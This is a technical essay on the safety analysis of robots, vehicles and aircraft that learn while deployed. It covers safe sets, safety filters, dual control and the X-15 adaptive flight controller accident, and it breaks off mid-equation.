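# Safety analysis of autonomous systems that learn while deployed

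## Safe sets, safety filters and the three kinds of learning in operation

Some robots, vehicles and aircraft keep changing after they enter service. A driverless car revises its estimate of what a pedestrian is about to do, a drone re-estimates the wind and the weight of its load, and a factory robot receives a new version of the neural network that moves its arm. Here, adaptation means any such change made during deployment. A safety analysis is an argument, usually mathematical, that a machine will avoid an outcome its designers have ruled out, such as a collision. Analysts mostly assume that the machine's beliefs, its model of its own motion and its control software stay fixed, and their proofs cover only that version of the machine.

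The mathematics behind these proofs goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Work on adding learning to it is much more recent. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods for keeping autonomous systems safe, puts runtime learning first among the field's open problems.

### States that have not failed and are already unsafe

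The state of a system is a set of quantities that is enough to predict its behaviour, such as position and speed for a car on a straight road. A control input is something the controller can set at every step, such as brake force. A disturbance is anything else that affects the motion, such as a gust, a worn motor, another driver or an error in the model. The dynamics model, x′ = f(x, u, d), gives the next state x′ as a function of the present state x, the control input u and the disturbance d. Analysts either bound the disturbance and plan for the worst case within the bound, or give it a probability distribution and accept a small chance of failure even when every modelling assumption holds.

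The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. The safe set contains the states from which some control policy, meaning a rule that picks a control input for each state, can keep the system out of the failure set forever. It is smaller than everything outside the failure set, because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. Analysts often settle for a part of the safe set that is easier to compute, provided that a policy can hold the system inside that part. The choice of part matters in practice because a robot restricted to states in which it never moves could stay safe but would do no work.

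For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, braking distance determines the boundary of the safe set. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a covers v²/(2a) before it stops. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), on a dry road that allows 8 m/s² of braking, the distance is 400/16 = 25 m. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it is 50 m. If the obstacle is 30 m ahead, the car is inside the safe set on the dry road but outside it on the wet road, even though it has not yet hit anything. With full braking from that point on the wet road, it would still hit the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s. Both distances ignore reaction time and assume that the controller has correctly identified the road as wet or dry.

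### The safety value function

For one car and one obstacle, school physics gives the safe set. For most other systems analysts compute it through a safety value function V, which assigns to each state the worst safety margin that the best policy can secure from there. In discrete time V satisfies the Isaacs equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The term g(x) is the current safety margin, which is negative exactly when x lies in the failure set. For the car, it is the gap to the obstacle in metres. The next state is f(x, u, d), and V(f(x, u, d)) is the worst margin still to come. The inner minimum, over d, selects the disturbance that does the most harm once the controller has acted. The maximum, over u, selects the action whose worst consequence is least bad. The outer minimum takes the smaller of the current margin and the worst future margin, because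 a single collision makes the whole trajectory unsafe. V appears on both sides of the equation, so the usual procedure sets V equal to g at some final time and works backwards until V stops changing. The safe set is every state where V is zero or more.

While the braking car is moving towards the obstacle, V = gap − v²/(2a). With 30 m to go on the dry road, V is 5 m, the distance that would remain after a full stop. One step of the equation confirms this value. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the speed is 19.2 m/s and the gap is 28.04 m, so V is still 28.04 − 23.04 = 5 m. After a tenth of a second of coasting, the speed is still 20 m/s and the gap is 28 m, so V has dropped to 3 m. Braking is the better action, and 5 m is less than the present gap of 30 m, so both sides of the equation equal 5 m. The inner minimum has no effect here because there is no disturbance. On the wet road,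 V for the same state is −20 m.

### Safety filters

A car whose only aim was to maximise V would brake unnecessarily, so engineers commonly separate the task from the safety requirement. A task policy proposes an action, and a safety filter running automatically alongside it checks the action and replaces it if it would take the system out of the safe set. The filter consists of a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy (the controller known to keep the system safe), and an intervention rule that determines what happens when an action fails the check.

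Suppose the task policy in the car on the dry road proposes coasting every tenth of a second, starting from a gap of 30 m. The first two proposals lead to states with values of 3 and 1, so the monitor passes them. The third, made at a gap of 26 m, would lead to a value of −1, so the filter rejects it and brakes fully, and the car stops one metre short. Safety at all later times follows by induction. The filter passes an action only if the fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterwards, so if the system starts safe, the fallback policy can always keep it safe, even if the filter never needs to use it.

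A least-restrictive filter overrides only actions that would take the state out of the largest possible safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that a task policy behind such a filter can still reach the best performance that the safety requirement permits. The filter also requires no information about the task. One drawback is chatter, a rapid switching between the task policy and the fallback when the task policy keeps choosing actions that would leave the safe set.

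Filters of this kind are in service. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter monitors a human pilot instead of a task policy. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots.

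The main families of safety filter differ in how they obtain the safe set. Reachability methods solve the Isaacs equation over the whole state space, normally on a grid. They yield both the largest safe set and the best fallback policy, up to numerical error. They are limited by the computation required, since a grid with 100 points along each axis has a trillion points in six dimensions. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous state variables. Neural networks can approximate V in larger problems, but the safe set is then no longer proven to be safe.

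A control barrier function (CBF) replaces the computed value with a function h that the designer supplies. The function h is non-negative on a chosen safe set, and the controller limits how fast it may fall by keeping its rate of change above −α(h), where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. The filter applies the permitted action nearest to the proposed one. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) compares this with plain switching on a car that approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The switching filter waits until 3.6 m remain and then brakes as hard as it can. With α(h) = 2h, the barrier condition starts to limit the car at 6.6 m, and the braking is smoother. Finding h is difficult because no general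 method exists, and functions built by hand tend to certify much less than the largest safe set.

Predictive filters avoid computing a large safe set in advance. At each step, the filter searches for a short plan that starts with the proposed action, or the nearest workable one, and ends in a small set already known to be safe, such as standing still. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) developed this design for learning controllers. If the search fails at the next step, the system follows the rest of the previous plan, which still ends in the safe set. The plan's length limits the speed that can be certified. In the comparison by Hess and colleagues, the plan covers 1.5 seconds, so a car with 5 m/s² of braking can be certified only up to 7.5 m/s. By the same calculation, the car at 20 m/s needs a plan of at least 2.5 seconds on the dry road and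 5 seconds on the wet one. The computer must also finish each search in time.

### What the guarantees depend on

Every guarantee these filters offer depends on their dynamics model and their assumptions about disturbances. Engineers collect such conditions in an operational design domain, which specifies the circumstances in which they intend the system to work, such as types of road, weather, speeds and the behaviour of other traffic. A proof for the braking car might hold only on dry asphalt. In rain, the car's filter would still compute a margin of plus 5 m at a gap of 30 m when the true value is minus 20 m, and the error would not be detectable from the filter's calculation alone.

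All safety claims about physical machines are conditional, including those made for filters. As Hess and colleagues point out, a filter enforces a safe set that someone has specified, and leaves others to define the domain, identify the hazards and check that the list is adequate. Safety standards for automated vehicles therefore require the system to detect that it is approaching or leaving its domain and to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The UN regulation on automated driving also refers to the domain and, as UN News (2026) reported, requires driving at least as good as a competent human's. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes operational design domains among the subjects on which manufacturers need guidance.

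### Reinforcement learning

Many of the task policies that filters supervise come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy acts, a cost or reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. The aim is to minimise an expected sum of costs, E[Σ γⁱ ℓ(xᵢ, uᵢ)], where ℓ is the cost of one step and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. The method can handle cameras, many joints and messy contact, where exact analysis fails. But because its objective is a sum, many good runs can offset a rare crash, whereas the Isaacs equation takes a minimum, which good runs cannot offset. Wabersich and Zeilinger put a filter between the learner and the machine because, they note, the most popular algorithms do not support explicit limits on states.

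### Belief, dynamics model and policy weights

Different kinds of learning affect different parts of a safety analysis. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, distinguishes updating estimates during execution, which leaves the parameters of the robot's models unchanged, from training, which changes them. For safety analysis, it helps to distinguish further between changes to a system's belief, its dynamics model and the weights of its policy.

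A belief is a probability distribution over something the system cannot observe, such as another person's intent, and it can change at every control step. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) simulates a car that meets a person crossing the road and does not know whether the person is on foot or on a Segway, or which of nine points the person is heading for. After each observed movement, the car multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of that movement under it, then rescales the probabilities. If the probability of a hypothesis falls below a threshold, the safety analysis no longer covers the movements that only this hypothesis allows. In the direction where their maximum speeds differ, the pedestrian moves at up to 2 m/s and the Segway rider at up to 8 m/s, so ruling out the Segway removes the fastest approach the car had to guard against. In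 the Isaacs equation, the belief changes the range of disturbances over which the inner minimum is taken. This gives the car more room to drive but introduces a new kind of error, because a wrong belief can exclude the movement that causes the collision.

Changes to the dynamics model alter f itself, the prediction of the next state. In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) built a barrier filter for a small quadrotor that compares 250,000 candidate wind forces with the last three measured movements, about 60 milliseconds of flight, and uses the candidate that fits best. They flew the quadrotor past an obstacle while a fan pushed it towards the obstacle. The quadrotor never crossed the safety boundary in eight flights with the adapting filter, but crossed it in six of eight with the same filter and a fixed model. The proof of the safety guarantee assumes that the retained candidates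 include one whose barrier prediction is no more optimistic than the truth, and that an admissible action exists. The flights are good evidence that fast re-estimation helps, but rather weaker evidence for the guarantee, because the filter retained only the best fit.

This division depends on what the learned component does, not on whether it is a neural network. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a quadrotor carrying 35% extra mass adjusted 100 numbers in a neural network during flight, about 1% of the network's weights. Those weights predict motion and do not choose actions, so this is also a change of dynamics model. Such changes can have large effects. The quadrotor in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) began at a cautious maximum of 2.0 m/s and reached 7.3 m/s after roughly 100 seconds of in-flight adaptation. Stopping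 distance grows with the square of speed, so with equal braking it needed about 13 times as much room to stop at the higher speed.

New policy weights change how the system chooses its actions. The update usually comes from outside the individual machine. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots pooled their successes and failures, a central system retrained the shared policy on them, and the new weights went back to the fleet. The retraining imitated the fleet's successful actions. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% (95 of 120 trials) to 98.3% (118 of 120) on two robots that had contributed no training data. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) follows the same cycle but uses reinforcement learning. Both methods aim to complete tasks, and a higher completion rate does not by itself show that the remaining failures are harmless. Robots in the first fleet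 could also run different versions of the policy at the same time, which leaves an analyst with no single system to examine. Gao and colleagues call for validating candidate weights before release.

The effect of a weight update on a safety proof depends on which component the weights belong to. If they belong to a task policy behind a filter, the proof still holds, because it covers any action the policy could propose. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main attractions of the approach, since the verification does not have to be repeated after each update. If the weights belong to the fallback policy or the monitor, the update changes part of the system that the proof covered. Even a new task policy may move the machine faster, closer to people or into new places, and so test assumptions about disturbances that were adequate only because the old policy avoided those conditions.

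## Why leaving learning out gives the wrong answer

Suppose a driverless car currently believes that the driver beside it will stay in lane. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, use this case to show what most safety methods do next: they compute a controller as if the driver will stay in lane for the whole period analysed. That is a static-information analysis. It follows the motion of both cars but assumes that the driverless one will learn nothing new. A learning-aware analysis also includes the rule by which the system will update its belief, its dynamics model or its policy weights. The argument for including that rule has three premises:

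1. A safety claim is about everything the running system will do from now on.
2. If the system adapts, its future actions depend on what it will have learned by then.
3. What it will have learned depends on its own actions and on the behaviour of others.

If all of these hold, an analysis with learning held fixed describes a different system from the one in operation.

A safety claim must cover all future time because a safe set is defined as one in which the system can stay safe "forever". A practical reason for this, according to Hsu and colleagues, is that a mission usually lasts longer than the period over which the robot plans, so a guarantee limited to the plan would expire before the mission ended. Future actions depend on learning almost by definition, since a system that updated an estimate but never used it would behave exactly like one that learned nothing.

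In most robots, as Gao and colleagues note, actions determine which observations become available later. There are exceptions, such as a car's thermometer, which gives the same reading however the car brakes. But measuring road friction does depend on how the car brakes. Under gentle braking, a tyre responds in nearly the same way on a dry road and a wet one. The difference shows only at high slip, when the wheel turns much more slowly than the car's speed requires. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) compares several ways of estimating friction in simulation, and all of them need high-slip manoeuvres. According to the paper, its own method will probably do worse in natural driving, where such manoeuvres are rarer. A car that always brakes gently may therefore never collect the data it needs to estimate its grip.

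In symbols, the running system is

x′ = f(x, π(x, b), d),  b′ = L(b, y)

where b is whatever the system has learned so far, π is its control policy, y is its latest observation and L is the learning rule. A static-information analysis replaces the right-hand equation with b′ = b. The two descriptions agree until the first update that changes an action, and after that they can diverge.

An analysis that leaves learning out is too cautious if it keeps guarding against possibilities the system will soon rule out. It can be dangerous if it relies on the system's present belief, because that belief may be wrong and the correction may come too late. Hsu and colleagues describe a robot in an unmapped building where nothing else moves. It travels slowly enough to stop within the space it has already found to be free. New observations can only add to that space, so every stop that was possible remains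 possible. Holding the map fixed in the analysis therefore slows this robot but does not endanger it. The car can be endangered by a fixed friction estimate, because a later observation can show that it has less room than estimated.

### A car on a road of unknown friction

Both errors can occur in the braking car example from the previous section. The car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Full braking slows it by 8 m/s² on a dry road and by 4 m/s² on a wet one. The car starts without information about the road's condition, but assume that half a second of full braking reveals it.

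If the car believes the road is dry, and the analysis treats that belief as settled, the car may wait until the obstacle is 25 m away before it brakes. On a wet road, braking over 25 m reduces the square of the car's speed by 2 × 4 × 25 = 200, from 400 to 200, so it hits the obstacle at 14.1 m/s. The car learns that the road is wet half a second after it starts to brake, which is too late for any action to prevent the crash.

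The car can prevent this by always allowing for a wet road. Its wet stopping distance, v²/(2 × 4), must then never exceed the gap, which limits it to 20 m/s at 50 m and 11.3 m/s at 16 m. On a dry road the 11.3 m/s limit is needlessly slow, because the car could stop from 16 m/s in the same 16 m.

A learning-aware analysis can use braking to test whether the road is wet. The car brakes fully at 50 m. If the road is wet, it keeps braking and stops just in time. If the road is dry, the car has slowed to 16 m/s after half a second, with 41 m to go, so it can release the brake and hold that speed until 16 m remain, then brake fully again. It stops about 4.1 seconds after it first braked, compared with 5 seconds for the car that guarded against a wet road throughout.

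This plan depends on the test being right. Suppose it wrongly indicates "dry" on a wet road. After half a second the car is travelling at 18 m/s, 40.5 m from the obstacle, and needs all of that distance to stop. If it releases the brake and waits until it reaches the dry stopping distance of 20.25 m, it hits the obstacle at 12.7 m/s. An analyst who assumed that any reading could be wrong would never let the car release the brake, so learning would bring no advantage. A learning-aware analysis must therefore also cover the ways learning can fail and specify some limit on how often or how badly it does.

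Engineers who work on emergency braking face the same choice. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a system that overestimates friction will brake too late, while one that underestimates it loses the driver's trust and may be switched off. Knowing that the road is wet is not enough to estimate its friction accurately, because the paper's range for the maximum friction coefficient of wet roads is 0.3 to 0.9. At 20 m/s, that range corresponds to stopping distances from about 68 m to 23 m. In the paper's simulations, an estimator that relied on the driver's ordinary inputs tracked the friction in use at each moment quite well, but its uncertainty about the maximum friction never shrank.

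Their remedy is to test the road without slowing the car. The system drives the rear wheels towards the limit of their grip while the front wheels compensate, so the car still accelerates or brakes as the driver asks. In a simulated Jaguar XE, one test identified the tyre parameters in half a second. The full cycle, including blending the test in and out, took about 2.5 seconds. In the example above, a half-second test of this kind could start at 60 m and finish at 50 m with no loss of speed. That leaves enough room to stop if the road is wet, and if it is dry the car can hold 20 m/s until 25 m.

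Sullivan and colleagues also had a problem with overconfident estimates. Their estimator keeps 10,000 candidate settings and favours those that fit the measurements. After a long stretch on one surface, the candidates bunch so tightly that the estimator is slow to detect a new surface. The designers therefore restore the original spread whenever the car's rain and light sensor registers a change, but a patch of ice under a clear sky might not trigger this reset.

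Hu and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a case where the unknown was a person, using 1,000 simulated trials of the pedestrian-or-Segway encounter from the previous section. A policy that treated the more likely type as certain failed in 11% of trials. A policy that guarded against both types never failed, but took 6.27 seconds on average. The learning-aware policy also never failed, and it took 4.73 seconds on average.

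The most informative comparison is with a policy that ignored any type whose probability was below 20% and guarded against the rest. It failed in 3.1% of trials. The learning-aware policy used the same threshold, but its analysis accounted for the possibility that a type could regain probability later, so it kept enough room in case that happened. All four policies were computed with the same numerical method on the same grid, so the differences in their results are good evidence about the effect of how each policy treats learning, though only for simplified motion and simulated people.

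### Dual control

Control theorists have worked on this problem for more than sixty years. In *Dual control theory. I* (1960), Feldbaum introduced the idea that a controller of an uncertain system must both steer the system towards its goal and disturb it enough to learn how it responds. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived general control rules for open-loop systems, which act without feedback, and closed-loop systems, and compared the two.

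Controlling a system and probing it to learn more about it can conflict, as when a car must brake hard to find out whether hard braking was needed. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts that dynamic programming, the backward recursion that also solves the Isaacs equation, gives the best compromise in principle but is generally intractable. Researchers therefore turned to the narrower question of when probing gains nothing.

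Their answer was a condition called "no dual effect". It holds when the controller's past inputs do not affect the remaining uncertainty about the state, as measured by its variance and higher moments. The controller's actions then cannot make the estimate better or worse. The system still learns, and its later actions still depend on what it learns, but an analyst does not need to consider actions taken to gain information. The 2026 paper shows that the condition fails even in a simple linear system once the sensor's accuracy varies with the state, as a camera's does with distance.

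*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) distinguishes feedback policies, which use only the measurements taken so far, from closed-loop policies, which also take into account that more measurements will be made and acted on. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) had already described a controller that anticipates both how it will learn and how it can use what it learns. A robot that reruns a static-information analysis after every observation has a feedback policy in this sense, because each run includes the latest observation but assumes that no more will follow.

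Bar-Shalom and Tse tested how much the difference is worth on a small problem. The state evolves as

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + c + v(k)

where v is random noise and the controller knows a and c but not b, the effect of its own input u. It has two moves in which to keep x near zero without using too much input. In the most striking of their seven cases, b is as likely to be positive as negative. On average a push does nothing, so a controller that ignores future measurements sets its first input to zero. With no input, the next measurement carries no information about b, so the second input is zero too. The expected cost was 24.10. Their closed-loop algorithm started with an input of 2.40, used the result to estimate b, and brought the cost down to 18.70. The best first input they could find, using 10,000 simulated runs for each candidate, was 1.67, at a cost of 17.60. The four rival methods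 all chose zero, including two designed for learning.

In each of the other six cases, a simpler method had a lower cost than the closed-loop algorithm. It planned as if no more measurements would come, then replanned when they did. Part of the reason, according to Bar-Shalom and Tse, is that the controller had to push anyway in these cases, and so learned about b by accident. Another is that two moves leave little time to benefit from an experiment. These costs are averages and do not measure safety, but the pattern suggests that anticipating learning should matter most when ordinary operation reveals little about a quantity the system needs to know, such as peak friction.

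Research on safety filters took up runtime learning late. In their review, Hsu and colleagues rank it first among the open problems because filters that assume the system's information will not change intervene more than they need to. *From Gambits to Assurances* (Hu, 2025) makes the same criticism and describes the method in *Deception Game* as the first safety filter to close the loop between safety and learning. Haimin Hu and Jaime Fisac worked on both the review and *Deception Game*, which is a reason to discount the ranking somewhat, but the argument from the three premises does not depend on it.

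### Guarding against every possibility

For some machines, the safety analysis does not need to account for learning. If a system always guards against every danger it considers possible, whatever it later learns can only rule some of them out. A slow delivery cart in a hospital, for example, can treat every visitor as someone about to step in front of it and still do its job.

*Deception Game* also provides evidence of the risk in replacing a worst-case assumption with a learned one. Hu and colleagues repeated their trials with people who sometimes moved in ways the car had ruled out as too unlikely. The policy that guarded against both types still never failed, while the learning-aware one failed in 3.3% of trials. They also tested a larger version of the scenario, with neural networks in place of exact computation and a person who was trying to cause a collision. When that person could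 make moves the car had ruled out, the learning-aware policy failed in 36.4% of trials and the fully guarded one in 8.1%.

But full caution also has drawbacks. In the same larger scenario, Hu compared two filters against a hostile person who made only moves that were still plausible under the car's current predictions. With the filter that considered only physical positions, the car exceeded the ten-second limit in 62% of trials. It hit the person or left the road in 22% of trials, compared with 6% with the filter that took learning into account. An exact worst-case filter should not have failed so often from states that were safe to begin with. The worst-case problem was probably harder for the neural network to approximate, so the extra caution did not make the car safer.

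In some systems, no controller can guard against every value that an unknown parameter might take at each step. Take x′ = 1.1x + bu, where b is either +1 or −1 and never changes, and suppose that failure means |x| > 1. Without control, x grows by 10% at every step. If an analyst treats b as a disturbance that may take either value at each step, then in the worst case the input never pushes x towards zero, so |x| grows by at least 10% per step whatever the controller does. By this analysis, every starting state except zero leads to failure. A fixed linear rule, u = −kx, also fails for at least one value of b. It multiplies x by 1.1 − k if b is +1 and by 1.1 + k if b is −1, and for any k at least one of these is larger than 1.

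A controller that learns can keep the same system safe. From x = 0.4, it applies u = −0.44. If b is +1, x goes to zero. If b is −1, x goes to 0.88, which is still inside the limit, and the controller can use this result to determine the sign of b and bring x back to zero at the next step. The worst-case analysis missed this because it allowed b to change after the controller had determined its sign.

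*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) proves a much more general result of this kind, for systems with known internal dynamics and an input whose effect is uncertain in both size and sign. The controller acts on its best estimate when it has enough data and adds a random component to its input when it does not. In one simulation of an unstable system, the controller did nothing for three steps because an experiment was not yet worthwhile, then learned the unknown parameters quickly from a single randomised input. The theorem limits the expected sum of squared deviations relative to the disturbances. It does not guarantee that the state will stay out of a failure set, so it answers the objection but does not provide a safety filter.

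Having to learn the system also weakens the guarantee a controller can give, and *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) calculates exactly how much for one class of systems. In these systems, each step stretches the state by a known factor α and turns it in an unknown way, and the sign of the input is also unknown. The smallest ratio of deviation size to disturbance size that a controller can guarantee is α + √(1 + α²), or about 2.6 for α = 1.1. A controller designed with full knowledge of the system could cancel everything except the latest disturbance, for a ratio of 1.

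### Filters that accept any task policy

Another objection is that a task policy's learning should be irrelevant when a safety filter is in place. A theorem by Hsu and colleagues confirms that the filter's guarantee holds whatever the task policy proposes, and on this view a policy that learns is no different from any other.

This is correct as far as it goes, and it is why engineers can put a learning policy behind a filter. But the theorem also requires the monitor to pass an action only if the fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterwards. This guarantees that a safe action will be available at the next step, but the guarantee can fail if the filter itself learns. Suppose the filter in the braking car learns the road's friction and currently estimates that the road is dry. At 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, it lets the car coast. A moment later the estimate changes to wet, and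 the car has far too little room to stop on a wet road. The filter applied its rule correctly at both steps, but no fallback can now keep the car safe.

Filters that change during use are already common in research. Some narrow the range of actions they predict for a person as they observe that person's behaviour. Hsu and colleagues say that such adaptive filters usually lose their guarantee for all future times unless the designer makes further assumptions about people. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a monitor that adjusts the threshold at which it hands control to the fallback policy. A neural network's safety values are least reliable in situations that were rare in its training, so a fixed threshold may be too loose in some situations and too strict in others. The adaptive threshold led to fewer unsafe actions than fixed ones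 did. But the original theorem does not cover a monitor whose threshold changes between steps unless the proof also covers the rule for changing it.

Hsu and colleagues state their theorem for an information state, which includes everything the robot has observed, and they require each check to hold for the next information state. A filter built to that definition would already be learning-aware, but it is hard to build because the designer must predict how every possible observation will change what the filter does.

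### Freezing the weights

Fixing the neural network's weights before release, which developers sometimes propose as a way to avoid the whole problem, removes only one of the three kinds of adaptation. The system's beliefs and its estimates of its own dynamics still change, because they depend on incoming data. Fixing the weights does make the system easier to analyse, since the software tested is then the same as the software in service.

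Hu and colleagues give the example of the Motion Transformer, a neural network that predicts traffic. At each step it takes in the recent history of the scene and outputs 64 possible trajectories for another car, each with a probability. Its weights stay fixed, but its predictions change as the history grows, and the robot's behaviour changes with them. The 64 predictions add 192 numbers to the eight that describe the physical state, so a learning-aware analysis has to handle 200 dimensions. Sullivan and colleagues' friction estimator also has fixed equations, but its 10,000 candidates change.

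Designers could also freeze the estimates. A static-information analysis would then describe the system correctly, because the system would learn nothing. In the friction example, the car would have to brake as if the road were wet even when it was dry.

### Learning that seems too slow to matter

The last objection is that learning changes the system too slowly to matter. This is often true of policy weights. If a fleet receives new weights once a week, no robot's policy changes in the middle of an emergency stop. Engineers can analyse each release as a fixed system, as long as each robot switches versions in a state that is safe under both.

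Beliefs and dynamics models usually change quickly enough to weaken the objection. The car in the example needs 2.5 seconds to stop on a dry road and 5 on a wet one, and it can learn which road it is on in half a second. The quadrotor in the previous section re-estimated the wind from about 60 milliseconds of flight data. Larger unknowns take longer to learn. In two simulations of his 2025 controller, with 10 and with 100 state variables, Rantzer found that it took almost exactly as many time steps as there were variables to bring the system under control. Whether that is slow depends on how soon the system could fail.

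A useful test is therefore to compare the time the system needs to learn something with the time it has left to act on it. If learning takes far longer than any manoeuvre that safety depends on, a static-information analysis of each manoeuvre is a reasonable approximation. If the two times are similar, the analysis has to include the learning. Adjustments on the same timescale as the motion can also feed back into the motion. Aircraft engineers met this danger early, most notably in the 1967 loss of an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive flight controller.

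## Adaptive flight control: when the adaptation itself caused instability

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. Only the third one built, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, a controller that adjusted itself in flight. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from almost nothing at the top of a flight to about 1,900 pounds per square foot lower down. A tail movement that has no effect in thin air can have a violent effect in thick air, so any fixed controller setting is a compromise.

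The MH-96 adapted by changing its gains. A gain is how far the tail moves for each degree per second of difference between the rotation rate the pilot commands and the rate the sensors measure. A high gain makes the aircraft follow commands closely, but if the gain is too high, each correction arrives late and overshoots, and the aircraft oscillates. The MH-96 raised its gains until a small oscillation appeared and then tried to hold them at that level, so its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data. Of the three kinds of adaptation, this is a change to the policy, but the parameters that change are one gain for each axis of rotation rather than a neural network's weights.

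The MH-96 flew 65 times. In thick air, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s, but it was better in thin air and during re-entry. NASA also found that the gain was usually not at the stability limit, where the system was meant to keep it. Play in the control linkages hid the start of an oscillation, so the gain could stay at its maximum after the tail surfaces had become effective again. Large commands caused a worse problem by saturating the electronics, which then no longer passed on the small, fast oscillation that the gain changer measured, and the gain rose past the stability limit. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and on two flights pitch control used all their available movement, briefly leaving the pilot without roll control.

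### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke apart and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* shows that many other things went wrong first.

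*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) describes a flight in which the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing one minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experiment because it was not considered flight-critical. Warning lights came on for the computer and the instruments. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the pilot, Adams, exceeded the specified bank angles, and the nose began to drift sideways. He later switched to manual control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air. His main attitude display had two modes, and from then on his inputs matched the mode that was not selected. Ground controllers, who had no display of the aircraft's heading, told him he was in "real good shape". He reported a spin 36 seconds later, at 230,000 feet and near Mach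 5.

The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of fixed size, which drove the tail surfaces back and forth between their limits at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

The accident board, set up by NASA and the Air Force, concluded that Adams lost control because he was distracted, misread his display and possibly had vertigo, with the electrical fault adding to his workload. Barshi and colleagues gave more weight to the machine and the organisation. They found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments, and judged that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. They attribute the break-up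 to loads from the limit cycle, which Adams would probably have prevented if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required. NASA's 1971 account differs slightly, saying that the saturated controller could no longer damp the motions left over from the spin, and that those motions broke the aircraft. In both accounts, the MH-96 contributed much more to the break-up than to the problems earlier in the flight.

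Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tried to reproduce the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of control effectiveness on one side of the tail. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, departed from its path near the top of the flight and spun, and its adaptive gains went into a limit cycle. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not rock its wings excessively and never recovered from the spin. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof completed the same simulated flight.

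Dydek and colleagues conclude from this that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but that conclusion is too strong. They assumed the 80% loss to represent a fault whose real effect on the tail they could not measure, and the electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin, according to the timeline of Barshi and colleagues. The simulation shows one way such an accident could happen, but it is weaker evidence about this accident than the later NASA reviews, which used telemetry.

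How the gain became too high matters for the argument about learning. An analysis with the gain held fixed would have shown the aircraft to be stable at one value and unstable at another. An analyst would have needed to include the rule that changed the gain to predict which value the MH-96 would reach after a spin, with its electronics saturated.

### What the stability proofs assumed

The MH-96 adjusted its gains by a rule of thumb. During the 1970s, theorists developed designs they could prove stable, most of which were forms of model reference adaptive control. In this method, a reference model specifies how the machine should respond to a command, and the controller changes its gains according to the tracking error, the difference between the machine's output and the model's.

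A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose that the machine obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u, where y is its output and u its control input, and that the reference model obeys dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r, where r is the command. The controller applies u = k_y·y + k_r·r. With k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 the machine would match the model exactly, but the controller does not start with those values. It adjusts both gains from the tracking error e = y − yₘ:

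dk_y/dt = −γ·y·e,  dk_r/dt = −γ·r·e

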